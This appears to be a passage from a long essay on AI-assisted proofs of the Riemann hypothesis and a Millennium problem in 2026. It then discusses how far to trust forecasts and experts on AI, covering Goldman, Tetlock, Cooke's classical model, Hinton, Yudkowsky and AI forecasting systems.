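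Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. The company had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so about 9% of them led to a published result and 6% to a full solution. The results covered 90 problems from an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important problems in mathematics, or 18% of the list, which is about twice the overall rate. If the ranking is reliable, the model did not succeed mainly on easy problems that people had neglected.

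The most celebrated result concerned prime numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the distribution of primes with the zeros of a function called zeta, the points where its value is 0. The zeros that matter all lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line, at 1/2. Until October mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver along each edge that gets thinner farther up the strip. OpenAI's model proved that no zeros in the strip lie beyond 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip.

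The zeros' positions limit how far the number of primes below x can differ from the predicted number. If there are no zeros beyond 7/8, the difference is at most about x^(7/8), ignoring smaller factors. For x = 10²⁴, that limit is about 10²¹. Under the full Riemann hypothesis, it is about √x, or 10¹².

Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said nobody had ever expected to see such a strong partial result without a proof of the full hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said of one proof in the release that "if a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics. His remark opens The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026). By 19 October, human experts had worked through the proof about the zeros, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

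On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes his account. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that had worked in a much simpler setting, and he found the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result, to 16 November. AI-generated mathematics from one company had therefore contributed to a far greater result at another within six weeks.

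The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had used two separate tools to confirm that the code proved the Riemann hypothesis exactly as Mathlib already stated it. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Several independently written programs had checked the steps, including two that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recorded that one of the independent programs accepted the complete proof in about 28 minutes.

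This ruled out a flawed result within a day, whereas checking a major proof usually takes months. Such checks are informative because some proofs fail them. Another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, announced his own proof of the hypothesis on the same day as Alpöge, in a 940-page manuscript written without AI. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes how about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and one unproved step that was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

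### A proof that nobody had read

Mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true before any of them could explain why. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has long promoted Lean, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

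The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede doubt that such a proof is worth much. They argue that proofs have a special standing in mathematics because anyone can, in principle, work through one without trusting anybody else. Nobody can do this with 17 million lines. In November 2026 mathematicians believed the Riemann hypothesis because they deferred to the checking programs that had accepted the proof, just as other people deferred to mathematicians.

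This is a good objection to calling the proof a triumph of human understanding, but it does not make the proof any easier to find. Understanding still matters because until people know how the proof works, they can't tell how hard the problem was for a machine. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively. If they do, mathematicians may decide that proving the hypothesis took less than they had supposed, as Hofstadter decided about playing chess. Even a short proof would have been hard to find, though, since generations of mathematicians had missed it.

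Work to simplify the proof began within days. McBurnett reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote it in about 300,000 lines. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in writing a readable 73-page account, which lists the steps still taken on trust. De Toffoli and Duede's objection will weaken if this work succeeds.

Others were more concerned with what mathematicians would do next. Terence Tao, one of the most respected living mathematicians, had argued in a lecture that summer that his colleagues should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining, checking and improving proofs. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT compared AI's effect on credit to strangers bringing a philosopher's stone, which turns other metals into gold, to a city that uses gold as money. Etingof has consulted for Anthropic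 since July, though he says he already held these views.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compared the news to waking up and finding the mountain outside the bedroom window gone. He also compared it to Move 37, a move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee that hardly any human expert would have played. These reactions show how large the change felt to people who know the subject, and how much they expect it to affect their profession. But none of them includes a probability, so anyone who wants one has to look at what people forecast beforehand.

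### Were the forecasts wrong?

In August and September 2025, the LEAP panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median estimates as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Estimates for 2030 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts giving at least 50% and another quarter giving 10% or less.

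The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes the solution, so a proof in September 2026 does not by itself refute the low figures. The institute waits at least two years after a solution is published and requires general acceptance among mathematicians. A solution would have to have been published by the end of 2025 to be recognized by the end of 2027. The answer for 2027 will therefore be no, and the experts' 10% will look slightly too high. The answer for 2030 is still open. In the only earlier case, the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years passed between publication and the award.

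The rule also makes it hard to tell from the forecasts what the experts thought of AI. A panellist who saw a 40% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2028, and a 50% chance that the institute would then recognize the solution by 2030, would answer 20%. Another who didn't know about the rule might also answer 20%, but mean that AI had a 20% chance of solving one by 2030. The proof is much more surprising for the second panellist than for the first.

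The panellists' written reasons help to tell them apart. Many who gave low figures mentioned the two-year wait, but others said that language models were fundamentally unable to do such work, or that it would take entirely new architectures. One expert thought the AI of 2025 could find new results only if they "would be very easy for top working mathematicians". That may have been true at the time, but the belief that language models could never do better was wrong, whatever the institute decides.

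This excuse does not apply to Metaculus's forecast on the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz reports that the forecast date for a proof was in the 2040s as recently as July and about 2035 just before Alpöge's announcement. Even after the summer's and autumn's results, then, the forecast was about nine years too late. Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters don't keep their entries up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, but not close to 2026.

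A separate Metaculus forecast that is easily confused with this one, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), covers any Millennium problem. Its median, from only 17 forecasters, was December 2035. For a proof to count, the AI must work independently and the proof must appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The Riemann proof may never count because Alpöge guided Claude.

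Some people had expected AI to solve a Millennium problem soon. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. But in June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said that AI was still "very far away" from contributing anything serious on these problems.

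Hassabis was much closer to the truth. The year and a half he predicted ended in mid-2026, and a proof for the problem he apparently had in mind came that September. But it came from OpenAI, and he had expected it from DeepMind. He also had a commercial reason to sound optimistic. The Clay president knew how hard the problems were for people, but the prediction also depended on how quickly AI would improve, and Hassabis had seen unpublished work that bore directly on this.

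In 2025 a listener could not know which of them to believe. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, had to decide whether Hassabis was exaggerating. In the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland calls that judgement the biggest influence on the forecast. Mayland gave 2% by 2027, because of the two-year rule, then 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The median forecast for 2030 was about 20% among both experts and superforecasters. If Hassabis's statement accounted for the whole difference between 20% and 40%, Mayland gave it a Bayes factor of about 2.7, much lower than if Mayland had simply believed it.

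LEAP's analysis suggests that this one statement divided the panel. Experts with high forecasts often cited it, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. Mayland suspected that some had never seen it. The Navier–Stokes proof was less of a surprise to those who had taken the statement seriously, and it gave them less reason to raise their opinion of AI again.

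### Does it matter that people named the problem in advance?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the Riemann proof differs from everything before it. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he accepts that people could reasonably have wondered whether AI was solving famous problems that turned out to be easy for it. But he says the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named beforehand as a warning sign, so nobody could have chosen it afterwards because AI had happened to solve it.

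Suppose there are 100 famous open problems. If AI is weak, each problem has a 3% chance of turning out to be easy enough for it to solve. If AI is strong, it has a 30% chance of solving each one. For simplicity, assume the chances are independent.

| Success | Chance if AI is weak | Chance if AI is strong | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 100 famous problems | 95% | almost 100% | 1.05 |
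| At least one of six problems named in advance | 17% | 88% | 5.3 |
| One problem named in advance | 3% | 30% | 10 |

On these numbers, a headline that AI has solved "a famous problem" is almost worthless as evidence, because even weak AI would probably solve one of the hundred, whereas the same headline about a problem chosen beforehand is strong evidence. The middle row fits the Navier–Stokes proof better, since OpenAI tried all six open Millennium problems and solved one. Some people would put the Riemann proof in that row too, because other Millennium problems, such as P versus NP, were also obvious candidates for a warning sign. Yudkowsky's argument is weaker in that case, but it still works.

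However, a problem that people named in advance may still be easy for machines. People had also named chess. Hofstadter did so in print 17 years before Deep Blue first beat Kasparov, and then concluded that he had been wrong about chess. The 3% in the bottom row of the table covers this possibility. The figure is small because the listener assumed that few famous problems are easy for weak AI, and a listener who is less sure of that should use a larger one.

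The range of problems AI solved is a better reason to think it has become more capable. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas OpenAI's October results covered most broad areas of mathematics, and most of them needed little computation. It would be a strange coincidence if hundreds of problems in different fields had all been easy for machines and hard for people. Even if they were, such problems would be so common in mathematics that it would make little practical difference whether AI had become more capable or the problems happened to suit machines.

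Yudkowsky also thinks the methods should generalize to anything that can definitely be tested, including improving AI. Proofs are an extreme case, because a computer can check one completely without any information about the world. Results in software or AI research can also be tested, but more slowly and with more room for error. The Riemann proof is therefore good evidence of how well AI can do work that computers can check quickly and completely, but weaker evidence about other work.

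### The market on P versus NP

P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. After the Riemann proof, the writer Patrick McKenzie noticed that prices on a prediction market implied more than a 50% chance that somebody would resolve P versus NP before 2028, up from 5% a week earlier.

A rise from 5% to 50% is tenfold, so by the earlier formula it requires the Riemann proof to have been ten times as likely if somebody was going to resolve P versus NP before 2028 as it was overall. If traders had given a Riemann proof that autumn a 2% chance overall, they would have needed to give it a 20% chance assuming P versus NP would be resolved before 2028. That is not absurd, because a system able to settle P versus NP that early would probably solve other great problems on the way.

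The differences between the two problems are a reason for more caution. Alpöge's argument builds on one that works for a simpler version of the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's partial result came six weeks before the full proof. By contrast, researchers have proved that several broad families of methods cannot settle P versus NP. A new method might settle it, but success on a problem with a known approach is limited evidence that AI will find such a method.

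Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, but he thought the old price of 5% had been too low, and he had no strong opinion on the new one. The starting price matters because going from 5% to 50% requires a Bayes factor of 19, while going from 20% requires only 4. The traders may have reacted so strongly to the proof partly because they had given the September and October results too little attention.

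He was more critical of the prices for other dates. He thought the market's 16% chance of a verified resolution before the end of 2026 was too high, since only 37 days remained. The prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 seemed to him far too low. Traders who think AI has an even chance of solving the problem within about a year should think it very likely to succeed within nine years.

Market prices can also include rumours, and rumours had prompted OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. McKenzie said he had placed no trades, partly because he did not think he had better private sources than other buyers. A listener who sees the price rise cannot tell how much of the rise comes from private information and how much from the Riemann proof. If they have already adjusted for the proof and then move towards the market price, they may count the proof twice.

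### A forecast of 0.05%

AI systems can also be poor forecasters of AI. Mowshowitz reproduces an answer, shared by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, in which Claude gave the Riemann proof a 0.05% chance (a surprisal of 11 bits) and said that anything above 0.5% would be "badly miscalibrated" for this kind of effort.

Claude's figure was tiny partly because the question covered only 40 days, but 0.05% was low even for such a short period. The Metaculus date implied an even chance of a proof within nine years. If the chance was the same every day, the chance in any 40 days was about 0.8%. That is 16 times Claude's figure and above the level Claude dismissed as unreasonable. The Metaculus date itself turned out to be far too late.

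When Claude later reviewed the forecast, it concluded that its biggest mistake was a different one, failing to treat the question itself as evidence. People rarely ask how likely it is that somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis within a particular 40 days, and they are much more likely to ask if they have just heard that somebody has. If such a question is 500 times as likely after a proof as at other times, odds of 1 to 1,999 become 500 to 1,999, and the probability rises from 0.05% to 20%.

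Human experts can make the same mistake when a journalist asks how surprised they would be by some result. If the question is oddly specific, they should consider whether the result has already happened. But if an expert raises their estimate for this reason, the journalist should not treat the higher estimate as evidence that the rumour is true, because the increase came from the journalist's own question.

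## Which signs show that a researcher's judgement deserves weight?

In 2025 Demis Hassabis said AI was close to solving a Millennium problem, and the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said it was still very far away. Most people who heard both could judge neither the mathematics nor the AI. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can have good reasons to believe one expert over another. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar ratings, the experts' interests, and their track records.

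A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks novices can still learn something from a debate, because an expert who answers every objection probably knows more than an opponent who often has no answer. But practised speakers can give the same impression without knowing more. In 2025 novices had little debate to watch because Hassabis was relying on unpublished work.

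Counting the experts on each side can mislead. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds nothing to the guru's opinion, because they would agree whether it was true or false. Even when followers are less devoted, their agreement can add nothing. If a second expert agrees with the first 80% of the time when the first is right, and also 80% of the time when the first is wrong, the Bayes factor of their agreement is 0.8/0.8, or 1, which means it provides no evidence. A second opinion counts only if the second expert might have noticed a mistake. More mathematicians would probably have agreed with the Clay president than with Hassabis, but many of them would have been judging AI by the same older models as the president.

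Credentials also reflect agreement among experts, since established experts award them, and both men had excellent ones. A researcher's interests are often the easiest sign for a novice to check, and here they counted against Hassabis, who runs an AI company.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence that an expert's judgement deserves weight. He argues that novices can check them without the expert's knowledge, because a question that is hard at one time can be easy at another. In 2000 only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Forecasts about AI can be checked in the same way if they name a date and a result that outsiders can see. One success with a yes-or-no question may be luck. It is more impressive to pick the right answer repeatedly from a great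 many possibilities, as engineers did when they worked out how to land a spacecraft on the moon.

As Goldman admits, novices can seldom get such records. Nobody had a list of Hassabis's earlier forecasts to compare with the Clay president's. Judging the issue oneself is worse. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls this extremely unpromising because experts' training gives them such an advantage.

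### Does reputation predict accuracy?

When people can't find a track record, they tend to rely on reputation. *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* describes forecasting contests that Tetlock ran from 1984 to 2003, in which 284 experts, including officials, professors and journalists, made about 28,000 predictions about politics and economics. The experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually lost to simple rules that extended past trends. Those with the biggest media profiles tended to do worse than their less famous colleagues.

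An expert's style of thinking predicted their accuracy better than fame did. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big theory, and foxes, who draw on many ideas. The hedgehogs did worse, especially on long-range questions in their own subjects. Readers can look for signs of either style in an expert's writing, such as whether the expert ever mentions evidence against their own view.

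These results don't give listeners a reason to prefer their own guesses. Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that other people did worse than the experts. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts have much the same biases as novices and are not significantly more likely to be right when judging under uncertainty. This claim goes too far for AI, since both experts and superforecasters forecast far better than the public in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

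*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested reputation more directly. At six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health rated how well they expected themselves and each other to do on factual questions in their field. They then answered between five and ten of these questions, such as what an unpublished experiment had found, discussed their answers, and answered again.

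Burgman and colleagues found that people agreed closely about who the best experts were. The correlation between how people rated themselves and how their colleagues rated them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94. Even strangers who had heard only a one-minute introduction agreed. But the ratings hardly predicted accuracy. A negative correlation between ratings and error means that highly rated experts tended to be closer to the truth. These correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 afterwards, and none was statistically significant.

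With only 13 to 25 people in each workshop, even a moderate relationship could have failed to reach statistical significance. The average correlation across workshops, weighted by their size, was about −0.18 in both rounds. If that is right, status did help, but it accounted for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy. Discussion helped much more, improving average accuracy in every workshop. Afterwards, the group's average answer was about as good as the highest-rated person's or better in all but one workshop, where that person did slightly better.

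*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016) had more forecasters and a cleaner test. Nearly 10,000 online workers did a simple task under 18 arrangements, such as different rates of pay or a comparison with other workers. DellaVigna and Pope told academic experts how much effort workers had made under three arrangements and asked them to predict the effort under the other 15. Of the 314 experts they approached, 208 gave complete forecasts.

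The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. But academic rank, citations, field and experience with the topic did not improve accuracy. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and PhD students did at least as well as the academics. The experts had expected highly cited colleagues to be more accurate.

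Undergraduates, business students and online workers were worse than experts at predicting how much effort people would make, but just as good at ranking the arrangements from least to most effective. The online workers' average ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one, compared with 0.83 for the experts. Expertise may therefore matter less for predicting which of several AI abilities will arrive first than for predicting when they will arrive.

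Later research on predicting experiments has mostly found the same. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the particular field made no difference. More confident forecasters were less accurate. The earlier experiment had found the opposite among students and online workers, so confidence is at best an unreliable sign.

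Knowledge of the subject has helped in at least one large contest. According to *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, teams of social scientists predicted social trends month by month for a year. On average, they did no better than simple statistical models or a sample of the public. But teams did better if they had scientific expertise in the subject, used simple models and relied on past data. UCLA Anderson Review reports that a record of publications on the topic also predicted accuracy, while the teams' confidence in their expertise did not. Expertise may have helped because the teams could study how each trend had behaved before, whereas a new experiment has no past results to study.

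Although none of these studies was about AI, they are a good reason to discount fame and seniority and to ask instead whether a researcher has worked on the precise question and knows the data.

### When does experience produce good judgement?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein disagreed about intuition. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions almost instantly. In 2009 they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the signs an expert notices to predict what happens next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs. An expert's confidence doesn't make up for the absence of either condition.

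In *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) reach a similar conclusion about probabilities. Their best example is weather forecasters, who give numerical probabilities, see the outcome within days and repeat this in all kinds of weather. For some types of weather, American forecasters' judgements were more accurate than the statistical methods available at the time.

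Feedback doesn't help people who ignore it. Wright and colleagues describe a study of blackjack dealers, who see thousands of hands a week. The dealers were no better than anyone else at judging how often certain hands occur, perhaps because they had no reason to pay attention. An AI researcher may similarly read about new results every day without noticing which ones they would have predicted.

Some forecasts also affect their own outcomes. Wright and colleagues repeat an example of a busy waiter who guesses which customers will tip badly and gives them poor service. The customers then tip badly, and the waiter concludes that the guess was right. This can happen in AI research too. If OpenAI had thought the Millennium problems were out of reach, it would not have set thousands of agents to work on them, and the absence of a proof would have seemed to confirm its opinion.

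Forecasts of benchmark scores a few months ahead come closest to meeting the two conditions, because scores often follow a trend and researchers soon find out whether they were right. But the trend can change, as it did when the length of tasks AI could complete began doubling about twice as fast, and few researchers write down forecasts they could learn from. Forecasts of when AI will match people at most work fail both conditions, because this has never happened and the feedback will come only once, too late to be useful.

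The same test applies to surprise. Mathematicians have years of feedback on which problems are hard for people, so their surprise that anyone solved a particular problem deserves a lot of trust. They have much less experience of which problems are hard for machines, and a new model can make that experience obsolete within months. A mathematician who uses the latest models every day is therefore a better judge of what those models can do than a more distinguished one who does not.

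### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

One can test who has learned good judgement instead of guessing. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed the best-known procedure, often called the classical model. Its defining feature, according to Resources' *respectability looming for expert judgment*, is that it checks experts against evidence and weights them by their performance.

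The organizers ask each expert the questions they want answered, along with ten or more test questions from the same field whose answers the organizers know or soon will. For each question, the expert gives a median, a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If a well-calibrated expert answers 20 test questions, about one true answer should fall below the low value, nine between the low value and the median, nine between the median and the high value, and one above the high value.

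Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by chance, stray at least as far from the expected pattern as the expert being scored. An information score is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration is too poor. An expert with narrow ranges that miss half the answers gets almost no weight, however famous they are. An expert with very wide ranges may be well calibrated, but gets less weight than an equally well-calibrated expert with narrower ranges.

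Critics objected that the early evidence for the method came from the same test questions that had set the weights, which makes any such method look good. In 2008, Robert Clemen held some questions back for scoring and found no reliable advantage over giving every expert equal weight. Abigail Colson and Cooke responded in 2017 by testing the method on 33 newer studies, using 80% of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the result. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 26 of them. Forecasts made with his weights were much more precise, though not as well calibrated.

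Testing is also difficult because the test questions must resemble the real ones, but even a little testing can reveal something that credentials do not. DellaVigna and Pope found that accuracy on one question predicted accuracy on the others. Experts who came 100 points closer on that question came about 9 points closer on the rest, on average, and non-experts came about 30 points closer. DellaVigna and Pope used such signs to pick out the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students, and this group did 15% better than the academic experts. Tetlock found that the best forecasters in the US government's forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015 stayed accurate over time and across different kinds of questions.

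A listener could apply a rough version of this to an AI researcher by asking for probabilities about ten results due in the next six months. The answers would help in judging the researcher's other short-range forecasts, but much less in judging their views on the long-term effects of AI, since the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found no link between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk.

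### Hinton's two forecasts

Building AI systems, judging what they can do now and forecasting their effects are different skills, and a person can be excellent at one without having practised another. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it "epistemic trespassing" when experts pass judgement in a field where they lack the necessary evidence or skills. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a great chemist who made unfounded medical claims for large doses of vitamin C. Many questions, such as AI's effect on jobs, belong to several fields at once, and Ballantyne notes that an expert in just one of those fields can trespass without noticing.

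Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the type of system behind modern AI. At a 2016 conference in Toronto, he said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

By 2025, American regulators had cleared hundreds of AI tools for radiology, but hospitals were short of radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

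Hinton's forecast combined a claim about AI with a claim about radiology. He was well placed to judge how quickly neural networks would improve at recognizing patterns, but he had no special knowledge of what else radiologists do, how hospitals adopt tools, who is legally responsible for a mistake, or whether faster readings would lead doctors to order more scans. His advice about training radiologists therefore went beyond his expertise.

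Hinton also changed his mind about something closer to his own subject. In May 2023, after leaving Google, he said he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even further, but no longer did. He soon gave a new range of 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". One of his reasons was that many copies of a digital network can share what each one learns, which brains can't do.

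If Hinton was right in 2023, his earlier forecasts had put AI's replacement of one kind of specialist too early and its surpassing of people in general too late. A listener therefore can't correct his forecasts by always shifting them in the same direction. He kept working on neural networks for decades when most AI researchers had lost interest in them, which shows excellent judgement about what could work but doesn't show that he can predict when it will.

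Hinton's 2023 announcement is good evidence that the newest models had learned in ways that someone who understood them deeply had not expected. His range of 5 to 20 years deserves less weight, because it also depends on money, computing power and research that nobody had yet done. His lack of confidence in the range was a point in his favour.

### How much should anyone defer to Eliezer Yudkowsky?

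A person can also be much better at having ideas than at judging how likely they are to be true. This was the main issue in a dispute about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who by 2022 was saying that advanced AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky's estimates more than to those of other intelligent people who have thought about the subject for a long time.

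Garfinkel's evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's dramatic predictions. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that powerful nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive by 2010, and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superhuman AI came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers with little computing power making a discovery that let their AI rapidly improve itself and transform the world. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

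Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked the examples because they looked bad, and that a complete list would look better. Some of the examples were also disputable, because they relied on his view that certain arguments of Yudkowsky's were weak. He later accepted that he had not done enough to show how to weigh these failures against Yudkowsky's long experience with the subject.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that Yudkowsky had been among the first to see that advanced AI might be dangerous, and that many people had since moved towards his view. People who never make bold claims have no embarrassing predictions on record. In a new field, Ngo wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought listeners should correct for that and still give Yudkowsky's general outlook a lot of weight. He thought the main benefit of deferring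 to such a person is learning which ideas to take seriously.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that exact probabilities matter to anyone who has to make decisions now. Suppose a charity works to prevent human extinction from pandemics. Its work makes a difference only if AI does not kill everyone first. Shah took Yudkowsky's probability of that catastrophe to be about 99.99%, in which case the work matters in only one future out of 10,000. At 50%, it matters in one out of two, so it is worth 5,000 times as much. Others in the discussion thought Yudkowsky's true figure was lower, but even at 95%, the work would be worth only a tenth as much as at 50%.

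Ngo and Garfinkel are partly answering different questions. Someone deciding what to read should give a lot of weight to a person who noticed an important problem early. But dividing a budget requires good probabilities, and Yudkowsky's confident predictions about technology had failed too often for his probabilities to deserve special trust. Being early isn't strong evidence of good calibration, because one way to be early is to become confident before the evidence justifies it.

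### Were the people who were not surprised better judges?

Yudkowsky warned against too readily trusting people who say they saw an astonishing result coming. According to a summary of his 2007 essay *Beware the Unsurprised*, people who seem unsurprised may have had a view too vague for any result to contradict, may not have absorbed what the result means, or may be trying to look composed.

Even someone who gave the result a high probability may be a poor forecaster. If a breakthrough arrives in the tenth year, a forecaster who gave it a 50% chance every year was less accurate overall than one who gave it 10% every year, despite giving the higher probability in the year it happened.

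| Forecast each year | Surprisal in the tenth year | Total surprisal over ten years | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 10 bits | 0.25 |
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 4.7 bits | 0.09 |

When the breakthrough comes in the tenth year, the forecaster who said 50% each year is much less surprised than the other forecaster and may get all the attention. Over the whole ten years, though, that forecaster's total surprise is more than twice as large, because each year without a breakthrough was also a surprise of one bit. If the breakthrough had come in the second year, the forecaster who said 50% would have had the better record. A listener therefore needs to know how long someone has been predicting a result, as well as whether they predicted it.

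Vague views are harder to score. Somebody who says AI "will keep amazing us" has allowed for slow progress, fast progress and everything between. Suppose a benchmark score can fall into any of ten equal ranges. A forecaster with no idea gives each range a 10% chance, while a bolder one gives a 60% chance to the range from 80% to 90%. If the score lands in that range, the Bayes factor in favour of the bolder forecaster is 6. If it lands elsewhere, the bolder forecaster does worse, because they left only 40% for the other nine ranges. Someone who gives no numbers never takes this risk, so their lack of surprise is no reason to give their judgement more weight. It is useful to ask them which results this year would have surprised them.

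Yudkowsky has made at least one specific forecast that did well. In late 2021 he gave AI at least a 16% chance of being able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, gave it 8%. AI reached that level in July 2025, which surprised Yudkowsky less than Christiano and far less than the superforecasters, who had given it 2.3%. But the Bayes factor between 16% and 8% is only 2, which is a small reason to prefer Yudkowsky's view of progress and almost no reason to adopt his view of extinction.

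Hassabis's forecast about the Millennium problems was even bolder, but he had seen unpublished work. Listeners should trust him more about what such work will soon achieve than about questions on which he has no inside information.

### AI forecasters

A listener can combine several researchers' judgements, or use prediction markets, public forecasting sites and expert panels. DellaVigna and Pope found that averaging as few as five experts' forecasts was much more accurate than relying on one. AI forecasting systems are a newer alternative. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters on questions about data such as share prices or economic statistics, and on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

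In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. These questions often require judgement about one-off events, so the result is more impressive than success on questions about data, where a machine can quickly look up long histories.

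The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for how hard the questions were. Failing to find a difference also doesn't prove that there is none. For Google DeepMind's entry, the p-value was 0.14, meaning that a system exactly as accurate as the superforecasters would show a gap at least that large 14% of the time.

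Good Judgment, the superforecasters' company, had raised similar doubts a few months earlier. It reported superforecasters' concerns that many questions favour machines with quick access to data, and that when enough systems enter, one will eventually win by luck. It added that the test leaves out teamwork, updating forecasts and choosing good questions. These objections still apply, although its claim that people were far ahead on market questions was out of date by July. Metaculus runs its own contests between AI systems and professional forecasters, and the professionals still had a clear lead in the spring of 2025. That was more than a year before the ForecastBench result, so it is weak evidence about the latest systems. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, which would allow a fairer comparison.

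AI forecasters have one great advantage by Goldman's standards. They can answer thousands of questions with fixed dates, so a novice can check their record without understanding how they work. Hardly any AI researcher has published even 20 such forecasts. But accuracy about share prices and elections may not carry over to forecasts of AI progress, such as Claude's 0.05% for the Riemann proof, where past data are a poor guide to sudden advances. To know whether to trust an AI forecaster about AI, a listener would need its record on AI questions, scored separately.

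## How should reports of surprise be discounted for selection, interests and shared sources?

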